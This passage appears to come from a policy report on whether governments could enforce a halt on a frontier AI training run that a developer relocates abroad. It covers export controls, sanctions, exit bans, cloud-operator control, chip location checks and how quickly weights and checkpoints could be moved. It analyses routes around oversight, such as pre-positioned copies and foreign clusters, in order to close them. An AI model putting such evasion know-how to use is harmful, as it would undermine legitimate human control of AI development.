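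| New chips for Malaysia | Exempt, with reporting | A licence requirement for every shipment |
| Rented machines in Europe | An American customer is not covered | A licence requirement for the provider's next chips |

A letter about new chips would have the strongest legal basis, since BIS has already sent such letters to Nvidia about sales to China, but it would take effect slowly. A letter covering chips already running in Malaysia would matter most for a halt, but its legal basis is the most doubtful. If the subsidiary bought its cluster to train models and keeps training models, neither the user nor the use has changed. BIS could try to define training in defiance of a halt order as a separate use, but that would stretch a rule about transfers to cover conduct.

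BIS would also need a legal reason for each letter. The military intelligence provision suits a model that Chinese spies might obtain, but it fits poorly when officials fear that a model would escape human control, whoever owned it. Kessler accurately told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", but limiting dissemination is different from stopping a model's development.

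BIS has two other ways to impose a measure that covers every developer. Mayer Brown suggests it could place models above some technical limit in a temporary control-list category called 0Y521. It could also issue another interim final rule. BIS filed the November rule for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later, before public comments were due. Drafting the rule took far longer, so officials would need a text ready in advance to use this option in an emergency.

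### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could directly regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June, when Mayer Brown cited it as evidence that BIS did not yet have this power. That evidence is reasonable but not decisive, because Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

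If the bill became law, BIS could act against renting out computing capacity without waiting for someone to ship a chip. An order like the one in June would also have a stronger legal basis. The bill would help less with a halt order because it concerns foreign users. It might cover the Malaysian subsidiary, which is a foreign company, but an American developer that rents machines in Europe under its own name is not a foreign user.

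### The AI Diffusion Rule's limits on compute abroad

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS rescinded in November, had come closer to dealing with American developers' foreign clusters. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), as the rule was formally titled, put conditions on where companies could hold advanced chips. It also created the entry for model weights, which covered only closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer has not published.

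A large American cloud company that wanted general permission to build data centres around the world would have had to keep half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could have placed no more than a quarter outside the United States and its 18 close partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. These limits would have applied before any emergency, so they would have restricted the capacity available abroad when a halt order came.

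These limits would not have restricted a large company much. A company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could have put 35,000 of them in Malaysia, where, at 40% of peak speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 12 weeks. The company could not have moved most of its work abroad, but it might still have finished a single training run there.

The Diffusion Rule also put obligations on buyers and cloud providers. According to JD Supra, some buyers had to promise not to transfer chips or rent out their capacity outside the partner countries. For shipments above 253 million units of processing performance, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first delivery. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) adds that a cloud provider at risk of assisting a violation was supposed to ask whether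 its customer meant to export the model it was training. A halt order could use a similar duty, because the provider would learn about a transfer before it happened. The rule was never enforced, so there is no evidence of how well providers would have carried out this duty.

### The free-speech objection

Developers could also challenge a control on weights under the First Amendment, citing cases from the 1990s about encryption software. The US government then treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued because he could not publish the source code of an encryption program without a licence.

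In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The judges objected in particular that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not get adequate court review. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before that panel could decide.

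In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the export controls on encryption, and it accepted that national security could justify some regulation of code. A district judge had already upheld the controls in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), where the government let an engineer export a book containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

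Weights are a harder case than source code, which people write and read. Weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument or an idea, so a court could decide that they are closer to a machine part. Developers could answer that publishing weights lets researchers study a model and build on it, much as publishing code does.

The *Bernstein* opinion would be most useful against a letter like the one in June, which set no standards for granting a licence and no deadline for a decision. The opinion is no longer binding, but another court could adopt its reasoning. The free-speech objection would be strong if BIS tried to stop a developer from publishing a research paper, and weaker if BIS stopped the developer from sending unpublished weights to its own subsidiary. It would be weaker still against an order to stop a training run, because a company training a model is not yet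 communicating anything to anyone.

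## Sanctions, blacklists and pressure on people

The US government can punish a company that runs a foreign computing cluster even if it cannot shut the cluster down. The Commerce Department can put the company on the Entity List, which cuts it off from controlled American technology. The Treasury can impose blocking sanctions, which freeze the company's property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Governments can also pressure founders and staff, as China did in 2026 with the AI company Manus.

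### What each measure cuts off

A committee of several US departments can add a foreign organisation to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation threatens national security or foreign policy. It need not prove that anyone broke the law. In November 2026 it listed Singapore's Megaspeed and six other firms, three of them in Malaysia, over a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not say a diversion had occurred. Anyone sending these firms an item subject to the EAR now needs a licence, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial.

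The Entity List does not restrict a company's finances. A listed company can keep dollar accounts, sell shares and employ Americans. It may also be able to rent American cloud capacity, because renting is not normally an export.

Blocking sanctions affect almost everything else. They bar "US persons" from paying, supplying, lending to or working for a blocked party without a licence. US persons are American companies, citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and anyone on American soil. The French judge Nicolas Guillou lost access to American digital services because of this ban. The sanctions also cover any company at least half owned by blocked parties.

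Blacklisting a company can be slow. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the Megaspeed investigation began in 2024 and that officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The listing came 18 months after that request. Nvidia acted much sooner and stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Officials would need less time to list a developer that had openly defied a halt order, because they would not have to trace shipments.

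### What a relocated developer would lose first

Suppose the developer in the worked case has moved its headquarters to Malaysia and is finishing its run there. If the US government put it on the Entity List, deliveries of new chips would stop at once and the supply of spare parts and updates to controlled software would stop next, but the installed chips would keep working.

Chip failures would not soon stop the training run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, chip problems interrupted training roughly 250 times in 54 days. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 1.5% of its cluster in that time, or a little over 3% in four months. A listing would hurt the developer much more when it needed the next generation of chips.

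Blocking sanctions would take effect sooner. On the first day, American banks would freeze the developer's accounts, and American engineers in Kuala Lumpur would have to stop work or risk prosecution. American software and cloud companies would also stop serving the developer, although the Treasury often allows a short period to wind down contracts.

Foreign banks would probably follow within days or weeks. A Malaysian bank does not necessarily break US law by paying Malaysian engineers in ringgit, but Washington can threaten it with secondary sanctions, which would exclude it from the dollar system. Few banks would accept that for one customer. Redwood Research expects ordinary payments such as salaries to become extremely difficult. The machines would run until the developer missed an essential payment or lost staff it could not replace. Blocking sanctions therefore have a fair chance of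 interrupting a run of several months, while the Entity List has very little chance of doing so.

### The emergency powers behind sanctions

Most blocking sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates mainly outside the United States, and must declare a national emergency. The president can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

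A developer that has become a Malaysian company clearly meets the foreign-interest test. If the parent company is still American, the Malaysian subsidiary probably has an interest in its own cluster and in any money or code the parent sends it. The Treasury can block American organisations too. In 2001 it froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, over its links to Hamas, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2003.

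IEEPA may also cover training that continues on installed machines, which export controls barely reach. It lets the president prohibit the "use" of property with a foreign interest, as well as its transfer. On a literal reading, the president could forbid the American parent to use the Malaysian cluster. IEEPA would be a much weaker basis for ordering a halt on the parent's machines in California, where a foreign interest is harder to find.

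The government would find it harder to show that the threat is foreign in origin, because an American company designed the model and began training it in the United States. The government could argue that the danger comes from the part of the training run that has left its control. Redwood Research thinks this condition has been read so broadly that it would probably cover frontier AI outside US control.

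The tariff ruling of February 2026 leaves ordinary sanctions intact. Six justices held that IEEPA does not allow tariffs, because the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax. They described the powers listed in IEEPA as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Redwood Research concludes that the ruling would not protect a departing developer, since a ban on transactions is not a tax. This conclusion is right about freezing funds, but a ban on training would be a newer use of the law.

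Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the president needs clear permission from Congress to use a power of vast economic and political importance. They refused to make an exception for emergencies, and weighed against the tariffs the fact that no president had used IEEPA to impose them in half a century. A developer could make the same argument against a halt order. The argument would need two more votes, and the government could answer that the text of IEEPA allows it to prohibit the use of foreign property.

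Even a developer that won such a case might win too late. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the lower courts paused their rulings against the tariffs, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided. That was about a year after the president imposed the first of them. A training run stopped for a year while judges considered the order would lose most of its value.

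### Whether weights are information or property

Congress limited IEEPA in 1988 and again in 1994 so that presidents could not use it to block trade in "information or informational materials". The exemption lists publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs, and covers information in any format. In late 2020 two federal judges relied on it to stop the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok. They reasoned that users exchange videos and other information on the app, and that the law forbids indirect as well as direct restrictions.

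A developer could argue that weights are information too. As with the free-speech argument, a court might answer that weights are closer to a machine part, and that Congress had books and films in mind in 1988. The exemption also leaves out some material whose export the government controls to prevent the spread of weapons, but the government may find it harder to apply that exclusion to weights now that they have no control-list entry of their own.

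The unfinished model is a further problem for the developer in the worked case. Treasury regulations generally limit the exemption to works already complete at the time of the transaction, so Americans may buy a finished foreign film but may not pay a sanctioned studio to make one. By that reasoning, a saved copy of a half-trained model might qualify as it stands, but paying to continue its training would not. The exemption would be most useful to a developer wanting to publish finished weights.

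A 2024 case about Tornado Cash helps show whether sanctions can cover published model weights. Tornado Cash is software that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide their origin. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. Part of it consists of blockchain programs that nobody, including their developers, can alter or remove. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit held that these programs were not "property" under IEEPA because no one could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

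A court would probably treat secret weights as property, because their developer controls who has them and can sell or delete them. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer exclude anyone, and the model becomes much more like Tornado Cash. The Tornado Cash ruling is binding only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it did not protect the people behind the software. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the Tornado Cash developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charge of conspiring to violate sanctions.

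### Listed developers that carried on

The Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is the best example of an AI company that has kept operating while on the Entity List. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025, saying its research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the listing would have no substantial effect on its business.

Its record over the next 13 months seems to support that. In March 2025 it raised more than a billion yuan (about $140 million), including money from the city of Hangzhou. It released GLM-4.5, a large open-weight model, that July. In January 2026 it sold shares in Hong Kong for about $560 million and released an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, followed in February.

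Zhipu could raise money so easily partly because the Entity List does not cover finance. The Commerce Department put SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, on the Entity List in 2019. In December 2021, just as SenseTime was selling shares in Hong Kong, the Treasury also used IEEPA to forbid Americans to invest in it. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American buyers and raised about $740 million before the end of the month, with help from Chinese state-backed investors. A company newly arrived in Malaysia might not have such investors.

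The listing may have harmed Zhipu even though the company survived. Measuring the harm would require knowing what Zhipu would have built with free access to American chips. In early 2026 it limited sales of its coding service because it was short of computing capacity, and engineers who had to adapt its software to Huawei chips could have done other work. Some of this burden would have existed without the listing, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to all Chinese companies since 2022.

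Zhipu is a poor guide to what would happen to a developer in Malaysia. It lost little because it had little access left to lose, and it had Chinese suppliers and a friendly government. An American developer that had always bought the newest chips would have much more to lose. The Zhipu case is good evidence that the Entity List does not stop a determined company, at least where its own government supports it. It offers almost no evidence about the effect of blocking sanctions, which the United States is not publicly known to have imposed on any leading AI developer.

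### How China undid the sale of Manus

China reached Manus through its founders and its buyer, Meta. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research on its own. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it laid off staff in China and rebranded Manus as a Singapore company, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Other Chinese technology companies had made similar moves while keeping ties to China, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing".

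Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. On 8 January, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, as Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports. By 27 April the government had ordered the companies to undo the sale.

The legal theory seems to have been that Manus took Chinese technology with it. One lawyer told Caixin that Manus's methods for planning tasks and interpreting what users want might be on China's list of restricted technologies, even though the company had no foundation model of its own. Moving the code to Singapore could then count as an export. On this theory, a company is still subject to its home state's rules after it relocates, and the move itself can violate them.

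China also barred Manus's founders from leaving the country. In August, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, a report in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞 citing the Financial Times, said the government planned to lift the ban. Chief executive Xiao Hong had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon. Regulators had told the company its operations would be safe once it had separated from Meta.

The companies carried out the order. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that from the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data and told its own employees to stop using the product. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale. By early September, Manus was independent again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). Stenlund (2026) confirms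 in *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* that the founders and investors had bought the company back.

Manus did not suffer much commercially. In October it raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, and by June its annualised revenue had reportedly grown to about five times what it was at the time of the sale (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026)). China reversed the sale but did not clearly reverse the company's move to Singapore, although Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China.

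The case is strong evidence that a home state can still reach a company that has formally left. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies saw it as a sign that China would no longer tolerate companies that circumvent its rules (China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026)). But the travel ban may not have decided the outcome. Meta earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from advertisers in China, so it had its own reason to comply. The buyers also planned to pay at least what Meta had paid, so complying would have cost Meta little.

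A halt order would be a harder test than the Manus case, because Manus built its agent on other companies' language models and had no frontier training run to protect. The separation took about four months from the order and more than eight from the sale. The developer in the worked case might have finished its model in that time.

### People and assets as leverage

China has since made exit bans easier to use against people who take technology abroad. Under rules in force since 15 September 2026, it can stop citizens from leaving if they break technology-trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return, according to the Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

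A state can impose an exit ban without a foreign court, and the ban can take effect within hours. But it works only on people who are in the country or who come back. Founders who expect a ban may stay abroad, and their home state then loses the founders and its leverage over them.

The United States relies more on the threat of arrest. In 2019 Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency researcher who lived in Singapore, spoke at a conference in North Korea without permission. Federal agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA and received a sentence of more than five years. An American engineer in Kuala Lumpur who kept working for a blocked developer would run a similar risk of arrest on every trip home, while the risk would be much lower for a Malaysian colleague with no plans to visit the United States.

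Pressure on people works best when the project cannot replace them. If only a few engineers know how to run the cluster, officials could stop it by persuading them to quit, whereas freezing the company's money might take weeks to do so. Pressure is much less useful once the project has enough foreign staff to take over their work. A government that holds the project's assets does not need to persuade anyone.

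A government can use relatives to put pressure on people who stay abroad, though this is morally much worse. In 2018 China stopped Victor and Cynthia Liu, two American siblings, from leaving after a family visit, apparently to make their father return and face fraud charges. They could not leave for more than three years, and their father did not return.

The civil-liberties objection applies well beyond such extreme cases. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that everyone may leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this right by law to protect national security, but only as far as necessary. China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. The US Supreme Court recognised a right to travel abroad in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), but in *Haig v. Agee* (1981) it let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents.

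A government can reasonably prosecute a director who knowingly defies a lawful halt order, provided the trial is fair. It is much harder to justify confining engineers before charging them, or punishing them for their general knowledge. Such measures could also weaken a halt in the long run, because researchers who fear being trapped have a reason to leave before any order comes.

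## Who controls data centres abroad

The operator of a data centre can stop a training run directly by suspending the customer's account or switching off the machines, whereas sanctions punish the developer for continuing. Whether the US government can get the operator of a foreign site to stop a run depends on where the site is, who runs it, who supplied its chips and what its contracts require.

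### Four kinds of hold

The host state has the most direct control over a data centre because the building is on its territory. If the data centre is in Malaysia, for example, Malaysian officials can enter it, question the staff, order the electricity company to cut the power, or seize the machines.

The operator's home state can give the company orders and punish it at home if it disobeys. It can demand records or order the operator to refuse or suspend a customer. Heim and colleagues think a cloud provider could probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model, and how much compute the customer has used. An operator could therefore stop a training run and confirm that it had stopped. The provider could not tell what data the model was learning from without access to the customer's files.

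The chip supplier's home state can use export controls to cut off further supplies. It cannot make Nvidia turn off chips already sold, since the company says its chips contain no kill switch. Export controls therefore take effect slowly, but they apply very widely. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every foreign AI project for which they had chip information. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

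A contract binds only the parties to it, but it can cover things that no statute does. For example, a buyer of chips might promise to suspend any customer that the US government names. If the buyer breaks the promise, the usual remedy is money, perhaps after a long arbitration, and the customer's training run may be over by then.

An American operator is most useful to the US government when it is not also the developer. In the worked case, the developer's subsidiary operates the Malaysian cluster, so the company that would have to stop the run wants to finish it. A cloud provider in Europe would lose one customer's rent by complying with an order to stop and, if it were American, could lose far more by refusing.

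### Who runs the foreign sites

Richardson and colleagues' survey is the most detailed public evidence on who operates data centres. The researchers searched for data centre projects in 193 countries in mid-2024, usually starting with a standard question to the AI search tool Perplexity, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

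| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (not Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies appear to run the biggest sites, and their share is even higher for AI. That share may be an underestimate, because more than a third of the investment had no identified operator. American companies accounted for about 75% of the investment with an identified operator.

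The researchers then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the US government might have some legal power over. They started with another source's estimate that 54% is located in the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. The same calculation with the AI figure gives 80%.

Both results probably overstate what Washington could reach. The calculation applies the survey's American share to every country outside the United States, including China, where American companies run very little and public information is scarce. The 54% also comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, which are used for much besides AI. Some of the planned sites may never open. About 12% of the projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations, rising to 30% in Malaysia.

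Individual countries also differ widely from the averages. In 26 countries, American companies were the only operators the researchers could link to any investment. But they found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in places such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. The survey predates the large Gulf deals.

### Where the chips are now

Epoch AI has more recent figures that count AI chips directly. It estimated in October 2026, from customs records and production data, that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. That leaves about 18% in other countries. If American companies operate 56% of that remainder, the same as their share of the AI investment in the survey, the US government has a hold on about 82% of the world's AI compute,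 either because it is on American territory or because an American company operates it. This estimate combines two datasets from different years, but it seems sounder than the 76% because it counts AI chips and treats China as out of reach.

The remaining 8% outside China is still a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If that was a tenth of the world's total, 8% would be about 1.6 million, or 80 times the 20,000-chip cluster that could complete 10^26 operations in under five months. Most of these chips are probably spread over many smaller sites and in use for other work, so a developer looking for one large cluster without an American operator would have far fewer options than the total suggests.

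Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these figures count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, and that most frontier developers rent. Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google, and OpenAI on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government would have to instruct only a few American companies to cut either developer off from most of the machines it uses, at home and abroad.

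This could change, as Epoch AI notes that both developers are reportedly interested in owning compute and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. If a developer owns its chips and runs its own sites, there is no outside provider for officials to instruct.

### From an order to a suspended account

Suppose the developer rents its European machines from the local subsidiary of an American cloud company. The US government would order the parent company to stop serving the developer. The parent would then instruct its subsidiary, and the subsidiary would suspend the account. If the parent manages accounts centrally, it may be able to suspend the account itself from the United States.

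The CLOUD Act of 2018 is the closest thing to a statute on control of data centres abroad, though it deals with data. It grew out of a case about Microsoft's data in Ireland, in which a federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in July 2016 that the law on stored communications did not cover data held abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) reports that other cloud companies then started to refuse similar orders, even in cases about crimes inside the United States. Congress settled the dispute while it was before the Supreme Court. The Act requires a provider to "preserve, backup, or disclose" data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is.

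The test is whether the company controls the data, wherever the server is. According to *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), Congress did not clearly define those terms, so the test can be hard to apply. An American parent that can open its subsidiary's files from headquarters almost certainly has control. Control is less clear if the subsidiary keeps its systems separate and its managers can refuse access.

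During a halt, prosecutors could use the Act to make an American cloud provider preserve and hand over usage logs from Europe, and perhaps the saved weights. A warrant for stored content requires evidence of a specific crime, so Congress would first have to make it a crime to defy a halt order. The Act has two larger limits. It covers only companies that offer storage or processing to the public, which probably excludes a cluster in Malaysia that the developer built for itself. It also only requires providers to keep or disclose data, so a provider could give investigators a full copy of the half-trained model and lawfully let the run continue.

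Congress could borrow the Act's approach for a halt statute by requiring providers to suspend any computing under their control, wherever the machines are. This would not give American courts power over a purely European provider. The Justice Department says their power over a foreign company depends on how far it has deliberately done business in the United States. If a foreign law forbade the provider to comply, an American judge would also weigh the two countries' interests.

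### Microsoft's suspension of Nayara

Microsoft's dealings with Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, show how quickly an operator can cut off a foreign customer and a host country can get that decision reversed. In July 2025 the EU added Nayara to its sanctions against Russia, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then suspended services including Outlook and Teams. Nayara objected that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and that it had lost access to its own data.

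Nayara had bought the services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, so it petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, alleging breach of contract. The court issued notice on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, just before the hearing. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reports that the judges recorded the immediate complaint as resolved and told Nayara it could return if the problem recurred. They did not decide whether the suspension had been lawful.

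Microsoft would probably have been more determined to keep the suspension in place if the US government had been behind it. The EU is an important market for the company, but it cannot put Microsoft's American executives on trial in the US, as the US government could if they defied a halt order. In that respect, a home state has more power over a company than this case suggests. The case also shows that a local subsidiary gives the host country's courts power over the company.

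Nayara's need was also much easier to meet elsewhere than an AI developer's would be. Outlook Business's *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* describes how the refiner turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company that also runs the news site above, for its communications. A developer that lost 20,000 chips could not replace them in a week. It might also lose its progress if the provider had the only recent copies of the weights.

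### The Gulf deals

The biggest American-backed sites abroad are planned for the Gulf. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi under an agreement between the U.S. and Emirati governments (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Its first large tenant is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 builds and that OpenAI and Oracle operate (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). G42 also pays for the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*).

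*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, were complete by early December 2026. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 200 megawatts could power roughly 140,000 of them. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about three weeks, and newer chips would be faster. A frontier developer could therefore do serious work there before the rest of the campus is built.

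The US government has fairly strong control over Stargate UAE because it can give orders to both operators, OpenAI and Oracle. That control would be weaker if OpenAI were the developer under the order, since officials would then depend on OpenAI to obey or on Oracle to stop its partner's run. The UAE has the territory, the power supply and, through G42, the buildings.

The public terms mostly cover who may use the chips. The two governments said they would reserve the campus's compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and check who the customers were. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "close coordination with the U.S. government" over the Abu Dhabi deal.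 But no publicly known term allows Washington to shut down a training run. To stop one, officials would have to go through the American operators, ask the UAE, or threaten to withhold later chip shipments.

An earlier agreement shows the weakness of relying on a private contract. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, G42 accepted security commitments that Microsoft could reportedly enforce by seeking financial penalties through arbitration in London. The US government would have depended on Microsoft to bring the case, and a penalty would not have shut down any computing.

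The US government may have less control over the Saudi projects. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, which plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in the kingdom. If Humain operates these sites itself, Washington will have no American operator to instruct. However, Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) notes that the Gulf projects depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI.

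*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to replace the single campus originally announced for the Emirati project with a network of smaller, hardened sites, after Iran named the campus as a target. The operators could presumably still suspend a customer at all the sites at once, but inspectors checking that a run had stopped would have more buildings to visit.

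*U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the two Gulf partnerships could become prototypes for later ones. Future deals could include an emergency suspension clause, which Washington would have the best chance of getting before it delivered the chips. In October 2025, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* reported that the first fifth of the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi was on schedule, while US export rules for advanced chips were still undefined.

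### Where the hold fails

A locally owned operator with no American business has little reason to obey an American order. Richardson and colleagues see few options for such sites besides chip controls and agreements with other governments. Withholding new chips from the operator would not stop it from using the machines it already has.

A host state could also seize a site from an American operator. Soldiers could occupy the building quickly, but running the cluster would be harder, because the operator's staff might leave and the parent company could lock accounts and stop supporting the software. To continue a training run, the host would need capable engineers and a usable copy of the weights. No government is publicly known to have tried to seize a frontier cluster this way.

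If the host succeeded, technical monitoring would probably not restore control. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none as adequate when the operator is a highly capable state. The study does not cover training runs, but the problem seems the same there, because many such tools depend on the honesty of whoever controls the machines.

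Chips also keep working when the supplier has no relationship with the user. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI compute. It used two methods, tracing how chips left legitimate supply chains and studying their resale in China. Even the low end would be enough for several frontier clusters if the chips were in one place. Trade records also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

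Location checks are meant to catch this kind of diversion. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Several servers together can narrow the chip's location to a country or region. By December 2025 Nvidia had built such software, but customers could choose whether to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

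Mandatory location checks would help officials notice if someone shipped the Malaysian cluster to another country. They would not show what the chips were computing, and they could not stop a run that continued in the original building. To learn what the chips were computing, officials would need usage records from the operator, which in Malaysia is the developer's own subsidiary.

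## How quickly a frontier project could move

If the developer restarts its run in Malaysia, officials have to notice and act before it finishes. A developer can copy a model across the world in under an hour, but a large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, so the time available depends mostly on what the developer still has to move or build.

The speed of a move also depends on what the developer did before the order. An American company might put a cluster in Malaysia to serve Asian customers and keep copies of its models there as backups. That is ordinary business and may be lawful, but if the company later fled an order, the move could take days instead of months. The times below are counted from the day of the order.

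### Five stages

Copying the weights is the quickest stage. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second would transfer them in about 37 minutes.

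Continuing to train a model requires more than its weights. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an account of Chinese AI companies' search for chips, explains that the copies developers save during a run also include the state of the optimiser, the software that decides how to adjust each weight. In a common set-up, the weights and optimiser state together take up about 14 bytes per parameter. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that is 39 terabytes, which would take about nine hours to send over the same link. The training data might add another 80 terabytes, the amount Chinese engineers took to Malaysia in one case in 2025, and sending it would take 18 hours. The developer in the worked case already has copies abroad and could skip most of these transfers.

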